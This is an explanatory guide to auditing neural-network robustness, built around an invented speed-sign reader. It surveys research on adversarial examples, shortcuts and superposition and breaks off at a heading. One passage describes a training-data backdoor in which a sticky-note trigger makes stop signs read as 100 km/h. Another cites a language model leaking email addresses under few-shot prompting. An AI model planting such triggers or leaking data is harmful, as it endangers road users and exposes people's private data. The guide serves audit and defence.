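# How to document and audit the robustness of neural networks

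## What robustness means and what an audit of it examines

A neural network is robust if it keeps working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. Such a change is called a *disturbance*. For a network that reads camera images, disturbances include fog, a dirty lens, an ageing sensor, and a person altering the scene on purpose to cause a mistake. Two parties must consider how much disturbance a network can take. The *provider* develops the system or puts it on the market, and makes claims about it. The *evaluator* judges those claims, and may be an auditor, a test laboratory, an authority or a customer.

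The example throughout is an imaginary car system that reads speed-limit signs. A camera behind the windscreen photographs each sign, a neural network identifies the speed limit in the picture, and the car shows that limit to the driver and passes it to the cruise control. All figures about the system are also invented.

### A program that nobody wrote

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, defines a neural network as a network of simple processing elements joined by links with adjustable weights. Each element takes in numbers, applies a non-linear function to them and passes the result on. In the sign reader, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the outputs are scores, one for each possible speed limit. The sign reader picks the limit with the highest score, which is only a guess if the weights are random.

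To train the network, people first label thousands of pictures with the right speed limit. An algorithm then feeds the pictures through the network, compares each output with its label and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times, with pauses in which the developer checks the network on separate pictures. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) describes two ways a training session can end. If the network reaches the required performance, the developer confirms the result on a test set that is independent of the training data. If progress stalls first, the developer abandons the session and starts another, from new random weights or with different settings.

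The developer chooses the data, the untrained network, the algorithm and the target, but nobody writes a rule that two digits inside a red ring are a speed limit. Whatever serves as that rule is spread across the network's weights. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) reports that there are often more than 100 million weights, which makes it almost always impossible to set them by hand. An engineer can print out every weight and still not learn why the network read an 80 sign as a 30.

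This approach is called *connectionist* because the system's behaviour lies in its connections. In *symbolic* AI, the opposite approach, a developer encodes the problem in a form that people can read, such as a decision tree. The distinction is not sharp, since software often sets the parameters of decision trees too, and a large tree can be too complex for a person to understand. In principle, though, someone can go through it branch by branch.

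Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) uses the older word "connectionist" where most people would just say "AI" or "neural network". Its *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), for example, uses the term "connectionist neural networks". The BSI has a practical reason for this. The 2021 white paper, which BSI staff wrote with testing companies and researchers, singles out connectionist systems because they have new kinds of vulnerability and because the audit tools for classical software are not sufficient for them. An auditor can read the code that makes the decision in ordinary software, but has to rely much more on what the network does when auditing the sign reader.

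### Robust in what respect, and against what

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 defines a system as robust if it can perform as well as before "under any circumstances". Taken literally, no system meets this definition, since enough mud on the lens will make any sign reader fail. The definition is deliberately broad. A note to it explains that it should cover hardware failure and other problems as well as unusual input data. But neither a provider's tests nor an evaluator's checks can cover "any circumstances".

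In *Lost in Vagueness*, a study of the robustness duty in the European Union's AI Act, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) replace the single definition of robustness with two questions: what has to stay stable, and against which changes?

The first question is harder than it looks because "performance" can mean several things. Tamponi and colleagues compare a video filter for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter should let through only harmless videos, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. The shoplifting detector may raise some false alarms if it catches most thieves. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error a system makes. For the sign reader, it also wouldn't show how often a 30 is read as an 80, which is a worse mistake than reading an 80 as a 30.

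A definition of robustness must also specify whether an output has to stay *the same* or stay *right*. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines robustness by unchanged predictions. By that definition, a network that misreads an 80 sign as a 60 in clear air and in every density of fog is perfectly robust on that sign. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, calls this being "robustly wrong" and gives no credit for it. That is surely the right approach for a safety claim, so "robust" here means that the acceptable behaviour persists.

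Robustness is usually divided into *natural robustness*, which concerns disturbances that nobody designed to cause errors, and *adversarial robustness*, which concerns inputs that someone chose for that purpose. Which of them matters depends on the use, even for similar networks. Tamponi and colleagues compare two networks that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested the first, which detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, with six kinds of deliberate attack. The second looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its researchers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. A hospital could learn little from either test about the other kind of robustness.

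A disturbance must also be judged against the *application domain*, the inputs and conditions for which the provider intends the system. ISO/IEC (2025), in a draft of Part 3 of the same series, give the example of speech recognition for the German spoken in Germany. Background noise is a difficulty within that domain, while Austrian German is outside it. A test with Austrian speakers can still inform users without extending the intended domain to Austria. The draft repeats the phrase "under any circumstances", but then requires the organisation to document the intended domain, specify the disturbances and set thresholds before the assessment. In practice, these requirements are close to the two questions posed by the standard-setters' critics.

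### The average case and the worst case

Two basic measures correspond roughly to natural and adversarial robustness. For the average case, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, use

$$R_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,P_{(x,y) \sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is an input, such as a picture of a sign, *y* is the right answer and *f* is the network. *D* is the distribution the inputs come from. *c* is one disturbance, such as a certain density of fog, and *C* is the whole range of disturbances, each weighted by how often it occurs. The formula measures how often the network still gives the right answer when a randomly chosen picture is disturbed in a randomly chosen way.

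The worst-case measure goes by the name of *robust accuracy*. For *n* test inputs it is

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\| \le \gamma} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i\big]$$

The symbol δ is an alteration to the input and γ the largest size that the rules permit. The bracket equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the minimum picks out the most harmful alteration. A picture therefore scores 1 only if the network reads it correctly under *every* permitted alteration. (Hendrycks and Dietterich write the minimum outside the probability, which taken literally means one alteration for all pictures. Real attackers can choose a new one for each.)

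Average success rate and robust accuracy can differ greatly for the same network. Suppose the sign reader may meet 1,000 equally likely patterns of faint sensor noise, and for each test picture exactly three of them lead to a wrong answer. If chance picks the pattern, the average success rate is 99.7%. Robust accuracy is zero, because an opponent could pick one of the three harmful patterns for every picture.

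Real networks behave much like this. Zhang and colleagues trained a common image network in the standard way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network correctly classified 94.85% of the undisturbed test images. Its average success rate was 97.64% under random noise of radius 0.03, but its robust accuracy was 0.0% under a strong set of attacks. The 97.64% covers only images that the network classified correctly without noise, while the 0.0% covers all test images. This difference explains very little of the gap, because the success rate under noise would still be at least 92.6% over the full test set.

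The average also depends heavily on the choice of *C*. When Zhang and colleagues raised the noise radius to 0.12, the same network's accuracy dropped to 47.07% with uniformly distributed noise and to 30.6% with noise from a bell curve. A provider's figure for "accuracy under noise" therefore means little unless the provider also states the type and strength of the noise.

Zhao links the worst case to security, where an attacker looks for weak spots, and the average to reliability where there is no attacker and it is enough to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level. That seems right as a starting point for choosing a measure. The sign reader needs both, because it will have to work in fog every autumn and someone may one day put stickers on a sign. The worst case is hard to measure because nobody can try every permitted alteration of a picture. Testers search for harmful alterations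 instead, and if they miss them, they score the picture 1 when it should be 0, so a test can overstate robust accuracy but never understate it.

### What a complete claim contains

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system will maintain stated behaviour under specified conditions and according to stated acceptance criteria. Listing the application domain and statistical confidence separately gives six parts: the system, its application domain, the behaviour, the conditions, the acceptance criteria and the statistical confidence. A provider's brochure might say that "the sign reader is robust to bad weather", but an evaluator can't test this claim because it doesn't state what behaviour the system must maintain or what result would be acceptable.

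| Part of the claim | What "robust to bad weather" leaves open | The sign reader's claim (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Which software, with which camera? | Network version 4.2 with the standard camera |
| Behaviour | What counts as working? | Gives the limit printed on the sign before the car passes it |
| Disturbances and their intensity | Which weather, and how bad? | Rain up to 10 mm per hour; fog with at least 100 m visibility |
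| Application domain | On which roads, at what time of day? | Fixed speed-limit signs on German country roads, in daylight |
| Acceptance criterion | How many errors are too many? | At least 97% of signs correct, in rain and in fog separately |
| Confidence | How sure is the provider? | 95%, from a random sample of signs |

Written out, the claim is: *On German country roads in daylight, network version 4.2 with the standard camera correctly reads at least 97% of fixed speed-limit signs before the car passes them, in rain of up to 10 mm per hour and, separately, in fog with at least 100 m visibility; the provider asserts each rate with 95% confidence.*

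The sentence is clumsy, but it is now testable. It also shows that the provider's promise no longer covers night driving or snow, which most drivers would call bad weather. The 100 m figure marks an *application boundary*, the level of disturbance up to which the provider still expects correct results, so the claim does not cover thicker fog.

The words "in rain and in fog separately" also matter, because a combined score can hide a failure in one condition. A reader that scores 99% in rain and 95% in fog would score 97% on an even mixture, which would conceal the failure in fog. The draft Part 3 calls for separate assessments where possible, and for a further one on meaningful combinations. The claim above does not yet cover rain and fog together.

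Confidence is the part of a robustness claim that providers can most easily forget. Suppose a provider claims that the network reads more than 97% of signs correctly in fog. If it reads 98 of 100 signs correctly in a test, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above roughly 93.8%, so the test is too small to support the claim. If it reads 1,960 of 2,000 correctly, the observed rate is still 98%, but the lower limit rises to about 97.4%, which supports the claim.

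### From test result to verdict

The 1,960 correct readings came from a *test*, in which somebody ran the system under specified conditions and recorded what happened. An *audit* begins with such records. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, who also compiled 44 requirements for robustness audits, tests produce observations, and auditors judge whether the evidence is adequate for the claim and state the scope and limits of their judgement.

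An evaluator who receives the fog result will need more than the figure of 1,960, because that figure can be accurate and still not support the claim. The evaluator will want to know whether the laboratory tested version 4.2 or its predecessor, and whether the fog was real or a grey haze that software added to clear pictures. It also matters whether the test used 2,000 different signs or 40 signs in 50 video frames each. In the latter case the confidence calculation is invalid, because the network tends to be right or wrong on all frames of the same sign together. Finally, the evaluator will want to know whether the provider set the 97% before the test or after seeing the result.

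How fully the evaluator can answer these questions depends on their access to the system. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and observe the outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect the weights and intermediate calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, documentation, data and internal test results. For the sign reader, this could include a dated test plan that shows when the provider chose the threshold, which the evaluator cannot learn by querying the network.

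Even a sound audit provides evidence only about the claim it examines. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* comes with a warning that an audit report does not by itself mean a service is robust enough for the customer's application, and that customers must assess the risk themselves. The agency has since drafted a broader audit framework and invited comments on it until the end of August 2026. According to usd's *A5* (2026), a notice from a security consultancy, the framework's first criteria are independent of technology and application. Such criteria cannot specify how much fog a sign reader should withstand. A carmaker that wants to sell the sign reader in Norway could have a favourable report on the claim above and still have no evidence about Norwegian signs, snow or driving in the dark.

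## Why the robustness of neural networks is poorly understood

No theory predicts the sign reader's behaviour in snow from its behaviour in fog, so the carmaker has to spend a winter testing it in Norway. Researchers do not even agree on why small disturbances cause errors. Most of the debate concerns *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered to cause an error, often so slightly that people cannot see the difference. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that there is still no consensus on why they exist, more than ten years after researchers first described them in neural networks.

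Competing explanations attribute neural networks' lack of robustness to the number of possible inputs, the network's arithmetic, the training data, the training procedure or the way a network stores what it has learned. A provider who accepts the wrong explanation may try to fix something that isn't causing the problem.

### The BSI authors' three root causes

In their 2020 article, Berghoff and colleagues trace the vulnerabilities specific to neural networks to their huge input spaces, opacity and dependence on training data.

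A common image network takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 8 bits per value. Each picture therefore has 1,204,224 bits, so there are 2 to the power 1,204,224 possible inputs, a number with 362,508 digits. Real photographs of traffic signs are a tiny fraction of these inputs, and the training pictures are only a sample of those photographs. For all other inputs, the border between the speed limits "30" and "80" depends on the trained weights, but no training pictures directly constrained it there.

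Because neural networks are opaque, their faults show up only in wrong outputs and are hard to find. This helps attackers who can tamper with the training data. In an example from the BSI, an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticky note and labels them as 100 km/h signs. The trained network classifies ordinary stop signs correctly and passes the usual tests, but it classifies a stop sign with a yellow note as a 100 km/h sign.

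The dependence on data also causes harm even when there is no attacker. A network learns correlations and cannot separate the accidental ones from the causal ones. Many developers also use data sets or partly trained networks from other companies and inherit any flaws in them.

All three points are sound, but they don't explain adversarial examples. The size of the input space is why nobody can test every input, but it isn't why wrong answers lie so close to ordinary pictures, since nearly all of those inputs are meaningless noise that no camera will ever record. Opacity makes faults harder to find but doesn't cause them. The puzzle, as Berghoff and colleagues describe it, is that adversarial examples rarely occur by pure chance, yet attackers can search for them efficiently. They also suggest that small changes can have large effects because networks are non-linear, whereas the best-known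 early explanation attributes adversarial examples to linearity.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are too linear. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If *x* is the picture, *w* the list of weights and η the alteration, the score changes from *w·x* to

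$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

Suppose an attacker may change each input value by at most ε. The attacker can increase the score most by raising every value that has a positive weight and lowering every value that has a negative one, each by the full ε, so that every change pushes the score in the same direction. With *n* input values and an average weight size of *m*, the total shift is ε × *m* × *n*. For an image, the shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit per pixel stays the same.

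For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, *n* is 150,528. Let every weight have a size of 0.01, and let each value change by 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The attacker's aligned changes and a random choice of signs then have very different effects:

$$\text{aligned:}\quad 150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

$$\text{random signs:}\quad \sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.015$$

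The second figure is the standard deviation, or typical size, of the shift when a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down. Most of the random changes cancel out, so the aligned shift is roughly 388 times as large, even though both alterations change every value by the same amount and look equally faint.

This ratio explains why random testing misses worst cases. Suppose the sign reader gives a wrong answer once its score shifts by 0.1 in the harmful direction. Only about one random pattern in 40 billion shifts the score that far. A laboratory that tries a million random patterns on the picture will almost certainly find no error and may record the picture as safe. An attacker who knows the weights needs only a small fraction of the maximum shift of 5.9, which means making just under 51% of the changes point in the harmful direction, compared with 50% by chance.

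Stronger random noise does not match the effect of an attack either. For a typical random shift to equal the aligned one, each pixel value would have to change by 388/255, about one and a half times the range from black to white. A network can therefore do well under random noise and fail completely under attack, as happened with the network that Zhang and colleagues tested.

Goodfellow and colleagues first tested the idea on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range in the direction given by the weights. People can still read such digits easily. A multi-layer network for all ten digits misread 89.4% of them under an attack of the same strength. When they trained networks of this kind on pictures with random noise of that strength, the error rate under attack was still 86.2%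 or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Including adversarial examples in the training data lowered it to 17.9%. A provider who adds random noise to the training pictures therefore gains almost no protection against deliberate attacks, at least of this kind.

In the linear account, the ratio of the worst case to the typical case is the square root of the number of inputs, so it should grow with image size. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) used sets of images built to vary the number of inputs in a controlled way, and found evidence that adversarial examples emerge more readily as that number rises.

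The linear explanation has gaps, however. If a network were linear around a picture, an attacker could calculate the best alteration in one step, but Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks using many small steps work better in practice. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity by following networks from a picture towards its adversarial version. This path crossed more bends in the network's function than a path in a random direction did, and the paper concludes that this refutes the linear explanation. That conclusion seems too strong as applied to the arithmetic, because small aligned changes can also add up in a function with many bends. But the result does mean that the sum above only illustrates how an attack can work and can't be used to predict how a real network will behave. The linear explanation also doesn't explain why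 training produces weights that make these particular directions harmful.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposes an explanation based on the training data. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, whether or not a person would notice it. For example, the newer 80 signs in the sign reader's training set might have a slightly different reflective foil, which leaves a faint pattern in the pictures. A network that uses this pattern will do well on the test set, but an attacker who can add the pattern to a picture of a 30 sign can make the network read it as an 80.

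Their definitions make this precise. For a task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a *feature* is any function *f* that turns an input into a number. It is *useful* if it correlates with the label, and *robustly useful* if some correlation remains after the worst permitted alteration δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

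A *non-robust feature* meets the first condition and fails the second. It helps on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse its meaning.

The key experiment used CIFAR-10. The researchers altered each training picture imperceptibly until an ordinary network put it in the wrong class, then labelled it with that class. A dog that the network classified as a cat, for example, was labelled "cat", so every picture looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful and scored about 10%, the rate of random guessing among ten classes.

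A network trained on the altered pictures scored 63.3% when the researchers had picked the wrong labels at random, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. In another version, they chose the wrong labels by a fixed rule, such as labeling all dogs as cats. The visible content then consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the new network still scored 43.7%. The second result is more impressive because a little correct visible information may leak into the altered pictures when the labels are random, whereas with the fixed rule any reliance on visible content lowers the score.

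The result also suggests why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar data pick up similar invisible patterns. In line with this, the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the types of network that learned most from the mislabelled pictures.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that non-robust features do not explain all adversarial examples. They cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples from which a new network can learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. So even if a provider could remove every non-robust feature from the training data, attackers might still be able to fool the resulting network.

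### Shortcuts and the luck of the random start

A misleading pattern can be visible to people. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a decision rule a *shortcut* if it works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other places, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the positions rather than the shapes.

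That rule was consistent with all the training data. Position, shape and the number of white pixels all gave the right answer every time, so a test set of the same kind could not reveal which of them the network used. Larger systems fail in similar ways. A network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and to make a reasonable guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Other networks recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. If most of the 70 signs in the sign reader's training pictures stand near junctions, the sign reader may rely partly on the junction to recognise them.

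Shortcuts are the most useful of the explanations for natural robustness, because an evaluator can look for anything that accompanies the right answer in the data but might be absent once the network is in use. They are weaker as a theory, because no formula predicts which rule a network will learn. Geirhos and colleagues only list four influences on it (the network's architecture, the data, the measure of error and the training algorithm). They interpret adversarial examples as "at least partly" a consequence of shortcuts, so these examples may also have other causes.

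D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a fixed recipe does not always lead to the same shortcut, so a provider cannot rely on finding it once and dealing with it. They trained 50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with the same architecture, data and settings. The networks differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They tested each network on ordinary pictures and on strongly disturbed ones from the benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich.

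| Test pictures | Average accuracy of the 50 networks | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The networks are practically interchangeable on undisturbed pictures, but they differ more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. The provider cannot distinguish these networks with the ordinary test, so which one it gets depends on chance.

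The same happened with ten networks that detect an eye disease in retinal photographs. The networks differed only in the random start of their last training stage, and their results varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. A carmaker that changes the supplier of its windscreen camera should expect similarly unpredictable results.

Underspecification explains why networks trained with the same recipe differ under disturbance, but not why all 50 lose so much accuracy. In the table, pixelation lowered the average network's accuracy by 56 percentage points, while the choice of seed typically changed the result by only two or three. Even this small spread matters for an audit, because if a provider retrains the sign reader with the same recipe and a new seed, the old fog results describe a different network.

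### The price in data and accuracy

More data might settle what training on ordinary pictures leaves open, but theory suggests that a lot more may be necessary. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018, for a simplified task in which the data follow bell curves, that learning to classify robustly takes far more examples than learning to classify at all. According to Salvatore and colleagues' summary, the number of examples needed grows at least with the square root of the number of input dimensions. Going from pictures of 32 by 32 pixels to pictures of 224 by 224 multiplies the dimensions by 49, which raises this minimum sevenfold. Photographs don't follow bell curves, so a provider can't use the theorem to calculate how many examples it needs. The theorem is still consistent with practice, since developers have made networks more robust by adding large numbers of artificially generated pictures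 to the training data.

It is less clear whether robustness also reduces accuracy. If some invisible patterns help to predict the label, a network that ignores them gives up useful information. Tsipras and colleagues reached this conclusion in a theoretical model, and Ilyas and colleagues found the same in theirs. Yet they also describe a very similar task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier for this task, and only training against attacks finds the one that is both accurate and robust. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples even reduced the error rate on undisturbed handwritten digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

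The trade-off between robustness and accuracy is therefore real in some tasks and avoidable in others, and no one can yet tell in advance which kind a practical task is. A provider who defends a fragile sign reader by saying that a more robust one would be less accurate should support that claim with measurements for that sign reader.

### The explanations of 2025 and 2026

The most developed recent explanation concerns how a network stores features. At each stage of its calculation, a network represents a picture as a list of numbers, which can be thought of as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Many researchers assume that each feature, such as "red ring" or "round digit", corresponds to a direction in that space. A space with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other, so a network that stores more than 500 features in it must use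 overlapping directions, which is known as *superposition*.

Overlap causes interference. If feature *i* is present with strength *aᵢ* and has the direction *vᵢ* (of length 1), then reading off feature *j* gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

where *h* is the arrow for the whole picture. The sum on the right is the interference. An ordinary picture contains few features at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can faintly activate many features whose overlaps all point the same way. If 100 features each overlap with "80" by 0.1 and the attacker activates each with a strength of 0.05, the reading for "80" rises by 0.5 although nothing in the picture looks like an 80.

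Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small artificial networks in which they could control the overlap between features. They calculated the best attack from the arrangement of the feature directions and compared it with the attacks that a standard search found. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the match was between 0.92 and 0.97. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, the overlap disappeared, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The arrangement also determined whether an attack on one network worked on another. Attacks carried over 5% of the time between networks with unrelated arrangements, and 98% of the time when correlations in the training data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

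The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and limited the number of dimensions in the last stage before the output. With two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes well, with a correlation of 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. The explanation thus worked best for a network too inaccurate for practical use. A further experiment partly addresses this objection. In a network without the imposed limit, stronger weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, reduced the number of dimensions the network used and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

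Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, consider that superposition may be the main cause of networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks. In their toy networks, more superposition meant more vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced superposition. They also examined ResNet18, a widely used image network, with a tool that splits its internal activity into separate features. In the last stage, an ordinary picture activated about 126 features and a strongly attacked one about 351, as one would expect if attacks work through many small overlaps between features. They could not change the amount of superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness, because nobody has a method for doing that. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that a formula for the attack does not by itself establish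 that superposition causes the vulnerability.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation instead. They consider all the inputs that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence, and measure how many independent directions these inputs vary in. Real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class vary in about 10 directions, but the inputs that an ordinary network confidently assigns to one class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. The network's "cat" region extends through almost the whole space of images and consists mostly of pictures that look like noise to people, so any photograph of a dog lies close to some part of it. Across 18 networks of varying robustness, those whose regions varied in fewer directions resisted attacks better, but even the most robust networks had regions that varied in about 250.

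The method may produce some of this striking correlation. To collect inputs from the "cat" region, the researchers started with random noise and altered it until the network was confident that it showed a cat. A fragile network needs only a tiny alteration, so the result is still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. The network would then get a high figure simply because it is fragile. The finding describes the problem vividly, but it is still unknown whether a smaller region would *make* a network robust.

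These newer results support the central idea of the older linear account, since superposition also works through many small contributions that add up, but they show that the account is incomplete. According to Stevinson and colleagues, linearity makes attacks easy to calculate, while the overlaps between features determine which directions are dangerous.

The result of the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues still holds, but researchers now disagree about how to interpret it. Ilyas and colleagues treat brittleness as a property of a feature in the data. In the superposition account, it depends on how a network stores the feature, so the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the altered pictures taught the new network something useful because they activated mixtures of useful features. If superposition is the main cause of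 brittleness, the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is also harder to avoid, because a network whose features overlap less can store fewer of them.

No explanation of adversarial vulnerability has replaced the others. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (July 2026) lists high-dimensional geometry, non-robust features, local linearity and several properties of the weights as possible explanations, and proposes another. They may well all be partly right, since an attack uses whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, and that can differ between networks.

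### What nobody can infer from a passed test

An engineer who loads a steel beam with one, two and three tonnes can calculate how far it will bend under two and a half. The test results extend to untested loads because a well-confirmed theory describes how steel bends. Neural networks have no comparable theory, so testing a network against some disturbances gives little evidence about how it will handle others.

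Among their 50 networks, D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between accuracy on undisturbed pictures and accuracy under any of the disturbances they compared, or between accuracy under one disturbance and accuracy under another. A network that was more accurate than the others on pixelated pictures was not reliably more accurate on pictures with motion blur. With only 50 networks, they could have missed a weak correlation, but a weak one would be of little use to an evaluator.

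When many networks are compared, those with more weights and more training data tend to do better on many kinds of disturbance, roughly in step with their accuracy on ordinary pictures. This tendency can help a carmaker decide which of two suppliers to try first. It cannot support a claim such as "at least 97% of signs correct", because it does not determine the error rate of version 4.2 in a snowstorm.

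Extending a test result to untested conditions requires justification, even within a single kind of disturbance. If the sign reader passes in fog with 100 m and 300 m visibility, it will probably pass at 200 m as well, and a few tests in between can make that more credible. Results in fog can't be extended to low sun this way, and there is good reason to expect that a network that passes with random sensor noise will fail on a sticker designed to fool it. The provider should leave low sun and stickers out of the claim until somebody has tested the sign reader against them.

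## Analysing what happens when robustness fails

A provider can't test the sign reader against every disturbance, so someone has to decide which ones to test and how many errors are acceptable under each. Both decisions depend on the *failure effect*, which is what happens in the car and on the road when the network gives a wrong output. More errors are acceptable in a sign reader that only displays the speed limit than in one that also sets the cruise control.

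A provider can analyse the effects of a failure without settling why networks fail. If a network misreads a sign and the car passes a school at 80 km/h, the danger to the children is the same whether the network had learned a shortcut or stored its features in overlapping directions. The analysis does depend heavily on how often the network misreads signs, which only tests can measure. The provider can start with rough estimates, use them to plan the tests, and correct the analysis when the results arrive.

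### From a disturbance to a harm

According to Berghoff and colleagues, this work starts in the planning stage, before anyone collects data. The developer defines the expected inputs, their distribution, the rare difficult cases and the performance the system needs. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) describes the later steps in more detail. It contains the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalog, which a German research institute published for developers and auditors.

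The provider first lists the disturbances it expects in the application domain. The catalog's examples include sensor noise, delayed data, objects in unusual positions, weather changes and adversarial examples, which matter most for systems in public places. For the sign reader, the list would include rain, fog, low sun, dirt on the lens, branches in front of signs and stickers on them. It should also include the speed stickers on the backs of lorries, which look like traffic signs but don't apply to the car behind.

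Next, the provider estimates how often each disturbance occurs and how strong it gets. Weather records and recorded drives can help with fog and rain. They don't help with deliberate attacks, because attacks don't occur at a steady rate and one success can prompt many copies. For attacks, the provider has to consider who could carry them out, how much effort it would take and what the attacker would gain.

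The provider then asks how the network may err at each intensity. It can report a limit that is too high or too low, report the right limit too late, report no limit, or detect a sign where there is none. These errors have different effects, so the provider traces how each one affects the rest of the car.

Suppose the network reads a 30 sign near a school as an 80. The car compares the reading with the limit in its digital map and shows no limit if the two disagree. If the map has no limit for that road, or has the same wrong one, the display shows 80 and the cruise control speeds up. Unless the driver notices and brakes, the car passes the school 50 km/h over the limit. Reading an 80 sign as a 30 is a milder error, but it can still cause a rear-end collision if the car brakes hard on an open road.

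Finally, the provider rates the severity of the harm. Poretschkin and colleagues put a system in their highest category for safety and security if a malfunction can injure people or cause very high financial damage. The sign reader belongs in that category because it is linked to the cruise control. For a more precise rating, they ask for the type and severity of possible injuries, the number of people affected and the costs.

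Combining severity ratings can hide the worst result, just as combining scores for rain and fog can. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) use published privacy test results in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* to show how their audit firm avoids this. The language model GPT-4 revealed email addresses from its input in 0% of trials without any prompting towards disclosure, in 51% after one example of disclosure and in 84% after three. The firm converts these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 and bases the grade on the highest. By the same rule, a sign reader that does well in rain but terribly in low sun should get the grade for low sun.

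The firm's thresholds also depend on the kind of failure. Revealing personal data that the model memorised in training is rated most severe at a rate of 30% or higher. For data that the user entered, the threshold is 60%, because that user is partly aware of the exposure. A carmaker could set a stricter threshold for errors that change the car's speed than for errors that only appear on the display. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe their thresholds as a first calibration, and an evaluator should ask for the reasons behind any threshold.

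### Which disturbances to handle and which to detect

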